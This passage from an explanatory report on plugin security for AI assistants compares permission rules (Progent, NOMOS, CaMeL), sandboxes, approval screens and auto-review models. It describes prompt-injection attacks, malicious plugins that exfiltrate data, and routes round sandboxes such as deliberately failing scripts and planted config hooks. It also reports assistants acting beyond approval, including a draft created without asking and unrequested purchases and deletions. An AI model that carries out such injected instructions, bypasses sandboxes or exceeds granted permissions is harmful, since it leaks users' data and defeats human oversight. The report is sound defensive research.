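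Some smaller projects include permissions in the manifest. In Pandora's *Plugin Manifest*, an example weather plugin declares the single web host it contacts, the one environment variable it reads, and the type of sandbox for its tools. *AEM Manifest Schema* proposes a format for skills, MCP servers and plugins that requires a permissions section. Software can check that this section is present and correctly written, but only a sandbox or a similar barrier can enforce the permissions.

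Companies can also use lists of approved plugins. *GitHub bringt Agent Plugins 1.0 in den produktiven Einsatz*, a German article, describes settings that allow or block plugins, marketplaces and individual MCP servers, with the servers identified by address, command or name. Such a list controls which plugins can start but does not limit what an approved plugin does afterwards. OpenAI relies partly on developers for that, and its *Security & Privacy* tells them to request only the scopes, storage and network access they need.

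### Progent: rules for each task

Researchers have built more detailed systems that check each tool call against written rules. One of the best known is *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). Its rules cover tool names and inputs, and it blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Progent works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
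2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, finds that the new rules would allow calls that the old ones didn't. Progent treats this as an expansion, which needs approval.
4. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that person. The solver finds that this only removes options, so the change takes effect automatically.
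5. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule for it, the solver detects another expansion, and the user can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which gives an assistant ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work and hides hostile instructions in the data the assistant reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to figures quoted by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) in *NOMOS*. On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

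Shi and colleagues obtained these results by approving every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The approval step therefore contributed nothing, and most of the protection came from the rules that the model wrote. The first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When people reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so reviewers would have had fairly few to consider.

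Progent assumes that attackers control the data, such as an email, and checks the calls that the assistant makes. Neither Progent nor OpenAI's constraints can detect a recipient that a tool's own code adds.

### NOMOS: rules from a written policy

Yu and colleagues at the company Corners took a different approach in October 2026. Their system, NOMOS, uses a language model once, to turn an organisation's written policy into rules. An ordinary program then applies the rules without calling a model.

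For AgentDojo's banking tasks, they compared it with Progent and with a simpler tool filter, in which a model chooses the necessary tools before each task and removes the rest:

| Defence | Level of detail | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Tool filter | Whole tools | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent | Tools and inputs, for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
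| NOMOS | Tools and inputs, from a fixed policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

In this test, the coarsest defence was the worst on both counts. The differences in completed tasks are uncertain because there were only 16 banking tasks, and NOMOS's loss of 8.3 percentage points could be due to chance. Progent also did worse here than in its own paper. Yu and colleagues had a fairly small open model write Progent's rules, while Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, so this isn't a test of Progent at its best.

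Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent were in two tasks where the user asked the assistant to pay a bill without giving the account number. Rules based on that request couldn't specify the account, so they allowed the attacker's account number as well as the right one. The NOMOS policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked the attacks in both tasks, but in one it also blocked payment of the real bill, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

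An attacker could still cause some harm without breaking the policy. In 8 of 288 attacked tasks, the assistant followed hidden instructions to send money but sent it to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

The cost varied greatly with the type of work:

| Type of task | Successful attacks, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
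| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

Four of the five successful travel attacks only made the assistant recommend a certain hotel in its answer, which involves no tool call that a rule could block.

On Slack, the defence made the assistant almost useless because the policy blocked actions on anything the user hadn't named. Many legitimate tasks there involve a person, channel or web address that the assistant finds by reading. An instruction such as "invite the new colleague whose address is in the team's notes" has the same structure as an attack. A rule based on where an address came from can't distinguish the two, so someone has to decide in advance which sources to trust.

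### Are detailed permissions too much work?

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActGov* that handwritten rules become harder to maintain as people add tools. If a user has ten plugins, each with ten tools that take four parameters, rules for every parameter would have to cover 400 parameters, which developers keep changing.

Badly written rules can be worse than none if they make people give up on them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to translate an assistant's instructions into an existing language for access rules. It reports from field testing that overly narrow rules lead developers to turn the protection off entirely.

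But the number of rules doesn't have to grow with the number of attacks. In the banking tests, Yu and colleagues used three rules against nine kinds of attack, because seven of the nine depended on whether the user knew the recipient. The makers of assistants could supply a few general rules by default, such as one that checks for known recipients, and companies could then add their own.

A language model can also write the first draft of the rules. ActGov gives a model the tool descriptions, examples of normal work and records of past attacks. A solver then searches for any situation in which the proposed rules would break a fixed safety requirement, and the model revises the rules until the solver finds none. An administrator then confirms them. The solver can check only the requirements that someone included. When the rules are in use, ActGov still relies on a model to determine some facts,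 such as whether an input came from an untrusted source, so a wrong answer can cause a wrong decision even when the rule is correct.

Rules drafted by a model need checking. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn an airline's customer service policy into rules, their software had to repair or reject 37% of the candidates because they couldn't work as written, compared with 13% for a retailer's policy. One retail rule blocked every action, including the two tools for logging in, until the customer had logged in. In a separate test, a telecoms policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model's rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue.

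Those mistakes get in the way of work, so someone will probably notice them. A rule that never takes effect is more dangerous. In one version of the office rules, a limit on unknown recipients checked an input called "recipient", but the email tool's input was called "recipients". The rule never blocked anything, and attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence. Plugin developers choose these names, so even a well-meant update could disable a rule by renaming an input. By default, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, which is safer here because a mismatch would stop the email and someone would investigate.

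Generated rules that have been checked can work as well as handwritten ones. In the airline tests, an assistant completed 47.6% of tasks under ten generated rules and 42.8% under 16 handwritten ones. When a leading commercial model generated the rules instead, the result was similar and the cost was $1.02. Someone still had to write the policy and define the conditions that the rules could use, which numbered 34 for three types of business.

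A company with written policies and a security team can probably manage that. A home user has neither, and would need the assistant to write the rules from each request, as Progent does. The plugin's developer knows best what the plugin needs and could draft the rules, but the rules are meant to restrain the developer. An assistant could safely use that draft to remove access it would otherwise have given the plugin, but not to add any.

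## Can isolation hold a plugin to its permissions?

Isolation can restrict what a plugin's own code does, because something outside the plugin, usually the operating system, controls what the plugin can reach. Rules about tool calls can't restrict that code once a call reaches it, which is how postmark-mcp was able to copy emails.

Isolation can restrict three things: the plugin's process and the files it opens, its network connections, and the information that passes from one plugin to another through the model. Several assistants have the first two kinds of isolation but often don't apply them to the plugins themselves. The third is still mostly a research topic.

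### Three harmful plugins in the same sandbox

Suppose a user runs a local calendar server in a sandbox with two lists. The file list lets the server read its own program files and write to one folder. The address list lets it contact only the calendar provider.

A program has to open files through the operating system, which refuses any file that isn't on the list. A proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, often enforces the address list. The sandbox blocks every other route to the network, so the server has to send the proxy the address of the machine it needs to reach, and the proxy connects only to machines on the list. Claude Code's sandbox works this way, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Its limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests, and they also apply to any programs the command starts.

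| What the plugin tries to do | Effect of the file list | Effect of the address list |
|---|---|---|
| Open a reverse shell | Limits what an outsider could read or change | Blocks the connection |
| Steal saved passwords | Blocks reading them | Blocks sending them to an unlisted address |
| Share the user's events with its developer through the calendar provider | None | None |

The address list stops the reverse shell because the outsider's computer isn't on it. But the sandbox has to be in place before installation. The npm command server opened its first connection while it was being installed, so a sandbox that started with the server would have been too late to block it.

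Each list limits the harm the password thief can do if the other has a gap. For example, if the user forgets to exclude a folder of keys, the plugin can read them but can send them only to listed destinations. The calendar's access token is harder to protect because the server needs it to do its job. One solution is to keep the token outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token and the sandbox gets only a credential with narrower access.

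The third plugin could get past both lists by adding its developer as a guest to every event. The calendar provider would then send the developer the details. The file list wouldn't prevent this because the plugin needs the events, and the address list wouldn't because the request goes to the calendar provider. Postmark-mcp would have gotten past both lists for the same reason.

A proxy that checks only the name of the destination can't distinguish between these requests, and Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. An organisation can use a proxy that does, but would still need a rule for which requests to allow.

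A similar gap remains when a plugin is allowed to contact only one address, but that address belongs to a large, general-purpose service with many customers. The restriction then gives much less protection than it seems to. For example, a plugin allowed to save backups to a file-storage service may also be able to upload the user's files to an attacker's account there.

### OpenClaw's native plugins

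OpenClaw has its own kind of plugin, called a native plugin, which can add tools, messaging channels, connections to models and background services. These plugins run inside the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process. The Gateway also handles authentication, access and connections to services such as WhatsApp and Slack (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*).

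A native plugin therefore has no boundary of its own. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* says it has the same trust as the assistant's core code and warns that a malicious one amounts to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process. A bug in a non-malicious plugin can also crash the Gateway. The project treats this as part of the design. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf*, a March 2026 advisory, records that a plugin's ability to run commands falls within the trusted boundary.

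Version 2026.8.1, which the project calls OpenClaw 2.0, didn't change this. Its release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe a pause for review the first time someone installs a plugin from an arbitrary source, and automatic recovery when an installation fails. Both are useful, but they apply before the plugin runs. As of late November 2026, native plugins still ran unsandboxed in the Gateway. OpenClaw recommends using a list of permitted plugins, but it checks only each plugin's identifier against the list, not where the code came from.

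OpenClaw has a sandbox for tools, such as those that run commands and edit files. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* listed it as off by default in May 2026. When turned on, it ran tools in a Docker container that had no network access and, unless the user chose otherwise, could not see the assistant's normal working folder. The Gateway stayed outside the container, so the native plugins running in the Gateway did too.

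As a result, the sandbox can contain a skill's script, which usually runs as a command. A native plugin runs outside the sandbox, even though it has far more power. According to OpenClaw, "compatible bundles" (packages in other assistants' formats) are safer by default than native plugins because OpenClaw currently treats them mostly as collections of skills.

The sandbox doesn't necessarily separate skills from each other. By default, OpenClaw creates one container for each agent (a separately configured assistant), and all of that agent's sandboxed sessions share it. A malicious skill could therefore change files that another skill relies on, even if neither can access the rest of the computer.

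### Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT's widgets

Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default, covers the shell commands that the model runs. Anthropic says that local MCP servers and command hooks run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. The sandbox would therefore cover a skill's script if the model started it with a shell command, but not a reverse shell in a local MCP server.

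The default file rules also protect more against damage than against theft. As of June 2026, a sandboxed command could write only to the project folder but could read almost the whole computer, including files that hold cloud credentials and remote login keys. The user had to exclude those files. The risk of theft was lower because the address list started empty and Claude Code asked before a command contacted a new domain.

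To cover everything, the user can put the whole of Claude Code inside a boundary. Anthropic describes several ways to do this:

- Its sandbox runtime, still a research preview, applies the same operating-system limits to the entire process, including MCP servers and hooks. It can also wrap a single MCP server.
- A container keeps the process in a separate environment with only the folders the user chooses to share.
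- A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, so it gives the strongest separation.

Wrapping each server separately, rather than all of them together, means each can have its own list of allowed addresses. A shared list has to include every address that any plugin needs, so the calendar server could also contact the code-hosting site that another plugin uses.

OpenAI's Codex starts with stricter settings. On the user's computer, the operating system lets it write only in the active workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that network access stays off unless the user enables it. A limit on writing doesn't stop a program from reading, so OpenAI also lets users make particular files unreadable. Users can also list the domains that Codex can reach. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval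 for unfamiliar ones.

These defaults may not extend to local MCP servers and hooks. OpenAI gives administrators separate settings for the sandbox and for which MCP servers can start, and allowing a server to start doesn't limit what it can reach. Remote servers run outside a local sandbox in any case. In OpenAI's service for building agents, OpenAI connects to remote MCP servers from its own systems, so the network rules on the developer's machine don't apply to those connections.

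By default, ChatGPT isolates one part of an app, the widget, which is an optional interactive panel in the conversation, such as a form or a chart. The developer writes the widget's code, but it runs in a sandbox that OpenAI controls, with restricted network access. The widget can use only data from tool calls and from what the user does in it, and it gets no permissions beyond those of the app's tools.

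That limits what a stranger's code can do, but it applies only to the visible panel, and the app's server still runs on the developer's machines. OpenAI warns that a misleading widget could encourage unsafe actions. If a widget shows a convincing password form and the user fills it in, the password could reach the developer through an ordinary tool call.

| Design | Default | What the boundary covers | What stays outside |
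|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw native plugins | No sandbox | Nothing | The plugin itself |
| OpenClaw tool sandbox | Off, as of May 2026 | Commands and file operations | The Gateway and its native plugins |
| Claude Code shell sandbox | Off | Shell commands and the programs they start | Local MCP servers, hooks, built-in file and web tools |
| Codex on the user's computer | On | Writing outside the workspace; network access | Remote MCP servers, at least |
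| ChatGPT widgets | On | The app's interactive panel | The app's server |

### What a sandbox costs its user

The main drawback of isolation is that ordinary work fails. OpenClaw's default container has no network access, so a skill can't download a package it needs. The container also lacks Node, the program that runs most npm packages. The user can build a different container or open the network, but each exception also lets a harmful skill do more.

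The way assistants handle these failures can weaken the boundary. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In the manual permission mode, the user gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed". But if the user has already set a rule allowing the command, Anthropic says the rule also approves the retry, with no prompt. A harmful skill could exploit this by including a script designed to fail. A strict mode turns these retries off.

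The sandbox may also fail to start. It doesn't work on native Windows, and on Linux it needs two extra packages. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. This is convenient for someone who only wanted fewer prompts, but a company that relies on the sandbox should choose the setting that makes Claude Code stop instead.

Even in a working sandbox, a session may be able to change settings that later take effect outside it. The assistant needs write access to the project folder to edit it, and the folder can contain such settings. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to the wrong configuration files can add hooks or MCP servers that run unsandboxed the next time Claude Code starts. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to some of these files. On a Mac it checks every write, but on Linux it lists the files to block only once, at launch, so it doesn't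 cover a project that the session downloads afterwards.

Codex's cloud version reduces this drawback by splitting the work into two phases. Setup can use the network to install software, and then the model works offline by default. OpenAI removes stored secrets after setup, before the model starts, which protects them from a prompt injection during the work. This gives less protection against a package with a harmful install script, which would run while both the secrets and the network were available.

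Isolation is easiest to justify for a plugin with a narrow job. A calendar server needs one address and one folder, so a tight sandbox would rarely interfere with it. A general programming assistant constantly needs new packages, websites and folders, so its user will probably loosen the limits until they block very little.

### Separating plugins inside the assistant

Sandboxing each plugin wouldn't have protected the office manager from the builder's quote, which contained a hidden instruction to send out the salary list. Each plugin used only its own files and addresses, and the list passed between them through the model's input, which neither sandbox covers.

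*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of tool chaining among the risks of MCP, along with shadowing. Two research designs from 2025 try to limit tool chaining.

IsolateGPT, by Wu, Roesner and colleagues, separates the apps. A trusted central program, the hub, receives the user's request. Each app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate model session and a separate memory. The manager's request to find the total and send it to Sam would go roughly like this:

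1. The hub works out that the request needs the file app and the messaging app.
2. The model in the file app's spoke reads the quote. The hidden instruction reaches this model, but this model has no messaging tool.
3. To get a message sent, the file spoke has to send the hub a request in a fixed format.
4. The hub asks the manager for permission and passes the request to the messaging spoke.

The hidden instruction can still lead the first model to read the salary list, because the file app has permission to read it. It can also lead the model to request a second message to the outside address. But this request now has to pass through the hub, where the manager can refuse it. The protection is weaker if the manager has already given the two apps lasting permission to work together, or approves the request without reading it.

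The separation works better against shadowing. A malicious addition tool's description stays in that tool's own spoke, so the model in the email spoke doesn't receive any instruction in it to change a recipient. The hub still needs some description of each app to choose between them, so a misleading description remains a risk, though a smaller one.

The overhead grows with the number of apps in a task. Each spoke needs its own model session, and each exchange adds messages and may add a question for the user. This matters little for a request that uses one app, but when a task moves repeatedly between a calendar, a mailbox and a map, the user loses the main convenience of having a single assistant that knows about all three.

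### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, separates the plan from the data instead of separating the apps. It uses two models. The first receives the user's request but never the contents of files or messages. It writes a short program, for example to find a quote, extract the total and send it to Sam. The second reads the quote and extracts the total, but it can't call any tools. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, carries out the steps.

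The hidden instruction reaches only the second model. That model might return a wrong total, but it can't add a step that opens the salary list, because the program already exists.

The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its sources and with the people allowed to receive it. When the program combines two pieces, a and b, into a new value v, the labels combine too:

sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

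readers(v) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The new value has all the sources of both pieces (the union, ∪), but only the readers that both pieces allow (the intersection, ∩). Suppose the labels in the office manager's case are:

| Data | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total from the quote | The builder | The manager, Sam |
| Salary list | The payroll department | The manager, the finance director |
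| A message containing both | The builder, the payroll department | The manager |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy lets data go only to permitted readers, the total can go to Sam, but a message that contains the salary list can't go to him or to an outside address, even if the manager's own request led to it by mistake. A policy can also check the sources of the recipient's address and refuse an address that came from the builder's quote.

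This is stronger than asking a model to ignore hostile text, because the limit doesn't depend on whether the second model recognises the attack. It has four important gaps:

- The first model can't plan around text it hasn't seen. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever Alice's email requests, the steps are in the email.
- False data can still cause harm. A quote that leads the second model to extract the wrong total could cause the company to pay too much.
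- The first model needs descriptions of the available tools, so a poisoned description could still influence the plan.
- Like other checks on tool calls, the labels don't cover what a tool's own code does.

The first gap explains much of the lost usefulness and resembles NOMOS's trouble with Slack tasks. CaMeL also needs a second model, and someone has to write the policies and supply accurate labels. If the payroll department's file has no list of permitted readers, the interpreter has to infer the list or request it.

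Assistants completed more tasks with FORGE, a 2026 system from Palumbo and colleagues. This suggests that at least some of the lost usefulness came from the design of earlier systems rather than from tracking data itself.

Hou and colleagues propose building some of this tracking into the protocol. In their version of MCP, each operation would carry a record of who requested it, on whose behalf, and how risky it is, so that a policy could use the history of a request as well as its contents. They support the proposal with practical examples and a list matching threats to controls. The record could help a company enforce one policy across many assistants, but a malicious server that received data with the record attached could ignore the record.

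### Why isolation ends at the remote server

All of these barriers act before data leaves. They can stop an assistant from sending an event to a remote calendar server or limit what it sends. Once the event arrives, no program on the user's side can see or control what the server's operator does with it.

The contract or the law may restrict the operator, but enforcement depends on someone discovering a breach. OpenAI warns that an organisation's setting to keep ChatGPT data in a particular region doesn't cover data sent to a custom MCP server, because the storage arrangements of the server's operator then apply.

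Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model, so the user's prompts and the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic or another model provider.

The most reliable protection is to send less, such as only free and busy hours to a server that schedules meetings.

Running a pinned copy of the server locally goes further, since the data may not have to leave at all. A local copy could reach the user's other files, but a sandbox that allows access to only a few files largely removes that risk. Blocking all network addresses would also stop the copy from sending anything back to its developer. This setup suits a plugin that converts documents or searches a folder. It can't work for a plugin that must reach an outside service, such as an online calendar, where the events are already on someone else's machines.

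## Who should approve a plugin and its actions?

A sandbox can't fully isolate a plugin that has to reach an online service, so someone still has to decide whether to trust it. That usually involves three decisions: whether to make the plugin available, whether to connect an account to it, and whether to allow a particular action. People easily mistake approval of one for approval of the others. For example, someone who installs a calendar plugin still has to decide whether to give it access to their calendar, and then whether to let it delete appointments.

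| Decision | Who usually makes it for a personal account | Who usually makes it at a company |
|---|---|---|
| Making the plugin available | The platform lists it and the user installs it | An administrator |
| Connecting an account | The user | Each employee, or sometimes an administrator for everyone |
| Allowing one action | The user or, increasingly, a model | The same, within limits that an administrator sets |

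In ChatGPT's business workspaces, OpenAI lets administrators switch each app on or off. Some apps may be on by default, so they may be available without an administrator having approved them. Each employee then signs in to the outside service and agrees to the scopes. An app that indexes a company's files in advance is an exception, because an administrator can connect it once for all employees, using a powerful account. The index copies each file's access rules, so employees should find only what they could already open, but a mistake by that administrator can affect everyone.

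With a local MCP server, which can act as soon as it starts, the first decision may be the only one.

### What an approval screen must show

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance has rules for assistants that offer one-click setup of a local server. Before starting the server, the assistant must:

- show the exact command, including all its inputs, without cutting anything off;
- warn that the command runs code on the user's computer and could be dangerous;
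- get the user's explicit approval;
- let the user cancel.

The ban on shortening the displayed command matters because a harmful command can begin with an ordinary package name and end with an instruction to send the user's private key to an outsider. The guidance also recommends highlighting risky parts, such as a request for administrator rights. Highlighting may help more than the general warning, which appears for both harmless and harmful servers.

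To approve a single action, the user mainly needs to know who will receive what. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor's screen showed little more than the tool's name, so the user couldn't see the stolen key in the call. A better screen would describe the action in plain words, including the recipient, the data, any amount of money and whether the user can undo it.

An approval screen is a reasonable check on the model's calls but a poor one on the plugin, because even a perfect screen can show only the information the assistant has at that moment. For a local server, that is a start command. For a remote server, it is an address and a list of tools, which would look the same if the operator began copying the user's data next month.

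### Do people read approval requests?

This problem is older than AI assistants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permissions and had trouble understanding them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

Claude Code users approve 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither source gives the number of requests. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a careful user will approve 97. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but the two rates don't measure the same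 kind of judgement, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users also avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with approval switched off, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can work for code, but interrupting Claude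 can't undo an email it has already sent.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the real level of care is probably lower.

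Almost all of them (98.1%) were more willing to approve requests that only read data. That preference helps avoid accidental damage, but it's a weak rule for protecting secrets. In the office manager example, the leak depended on the assistant reading the salary list.

### Two experiments with different results

Anthropic tested how carefully people check approval requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

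Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is still good evidence that repetition makes people less careful.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for the person to decide.

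| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people who decided everything | Approved by people who had a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
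| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |

People who made every approval decision themselves blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They may have wanted some of the actions they approved, such as the call to the airport. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, described in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many technical ones. In real plugin use, dangerous actions are probably rare, as in Anthropic's test, but a calendar or email plugin can describe its actions as plainly as Yan did. Even under Yan's favourable conditions, about a third of participants let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the task.

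### What administrators can control

Administrators can settle many of these questions before an employee sees a request. OpenAI's June 2026 paper on app security describes role-based controls, so a company could give one group of employees access to Google Drive and another access to Notion. Each app also has separate read and write settings. The safest choice for actions that a developer adds later is to keep them off until an administrator reviews them, although the company then needs someone to do the reviews.

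Administrators can also choose how often ChatGPT asks employees for confirmation:

- before every read and write;
- only before writes;
- only before important or sensitive actions;
- less often still, subject to OpenAI's own safety rules.

Elsewhere in the same paper, OpenAI says that all writes to outside services require confirmation. A company that relies on that confirmation should therefore test its own settings.

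An approved list in the company's workspace doesn't stop an employee from connecting a work account, such as one for SharePoint, to a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI lets a company block such connections by claiming its email domain. When someone connects an app, OpenAI checks the email address of the account they signed in to. If the address belongs to a claimed domain and the workspace isn't authorised for that domain, OpenAI rejects the connection. This check can't stop an employee from uploading a file by hand or using another company's assistant.

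ChatGPT and Codex also have separate controls. Restricting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT doesn't restrict them in Codex's command-line or code-editor versions, so an administrator has to restrict them separately in Codex's own settings.

Anthropic's comparable settings for Claude Code let an administrator set the default approval mode for the whole organisation, turn off automated approval, and add rules for actions it must never allow, even if an employee asks. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used these settings to make automated approval the default for all 550 employees.

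Permission settings don't always work as their names suggest. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five Anthropic and OpenAI products in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had classified the user's request as already implying permission. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool.

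ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any of them in advance. But its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such permissions and opened Gmail without asking. A restriction on an email plugin is much less useful if the assistant can reach the same mailbox through a browser.

### How a model approves actions

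In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. By 12 November 2026, this was how interactive sessions started on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic was also extending it to most of its other Claude apps. Its engineers describe the process in Claude Code as follows:

1. The assistant automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those that match the user's narrower rules.
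2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually review and reverse later.
3. A model checks everything else, including calls to plugins. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

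The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls or anything else that Claude wrote. A hidden instruction in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and Claude can't argue it into approving a call. But it may not be able to tell where a detail came from. For example, an address in a call that the user never mentioned could have come from the user's contacts or from a stranger's email.

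*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature that OpenAI added to Codex in April 2026. The reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the sandbox's file and network limits stay the same. Actions inside the sandbox get no review, but the sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do. Claude Code depends more on its reviewer because its sandbox is off by default.

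### How often the reviewing model is wrong

The results for Claude Code vary greatly with the test:

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 actions | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253 actions, safe and dangerous | 81% |

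Anthropic ran or commissioned the first three tests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the last one independently, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote tasks that made the user's goal clear but not how far the permission extended, such as which files a clean-up should cover. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, so they never reached the reviewer. Among the 160 actions that did, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

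Ji and colleagues don't present 81% as a rate for ordinary work, and they ran the test by April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Those improvements cut missed attacks from 12% to 7% in a later exercise with the safety firm Apollo Research. But ambiguous requests are common, and Anthropic found the same weakness in its own test. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

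In a prompt injection test that Anthropic also commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated approval. Even without it, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. Automated review made a clearer difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automated review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

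In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of these results. He doubts that any reviewer of this kind could stop a malicious third-party package. His doubt seems justified for plugins, because the reviewer judges the call and may be unable to inspect the code that carries it out.

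### Choosing who decides

An approved list is the best way to deal with a plugin's hidden behaviour. An administrator can examine the developer, the code and the scopes once, without interrupting a task. Such a check could have kept out postmark-mcp, whereas approving each email would not have exposed the hidden copies it sent. The list's main weakness is that an approved plugin may later change, so versions must be pinned and someone must maintain the list. This suits a company with security staff, but a home user has to rely on the platform's directory and the quality of its review.

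Standing rules protect people only if they remove the need to ask again. Yan asked a third group, of 35 people, to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%), fewer than the people who decided on every action, and participants had approved most of the actions that went through. The "never" rules blocked every excessive action they covered. An administrator can set a "never" rule for employees, but it will also block the occasional legitimate exception.

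Asking the user to confirm an action is most useful when approval depends on what the user meant. For example, an office manager may be the only person who knows whether the outside accountant should receive the salary list. But people stop reading confirmation requests that appear constantly, so an assistant should ask only before actions that are infrequent, have serious consequences and can be described plainly, such as a payment or a message to a new recipient.

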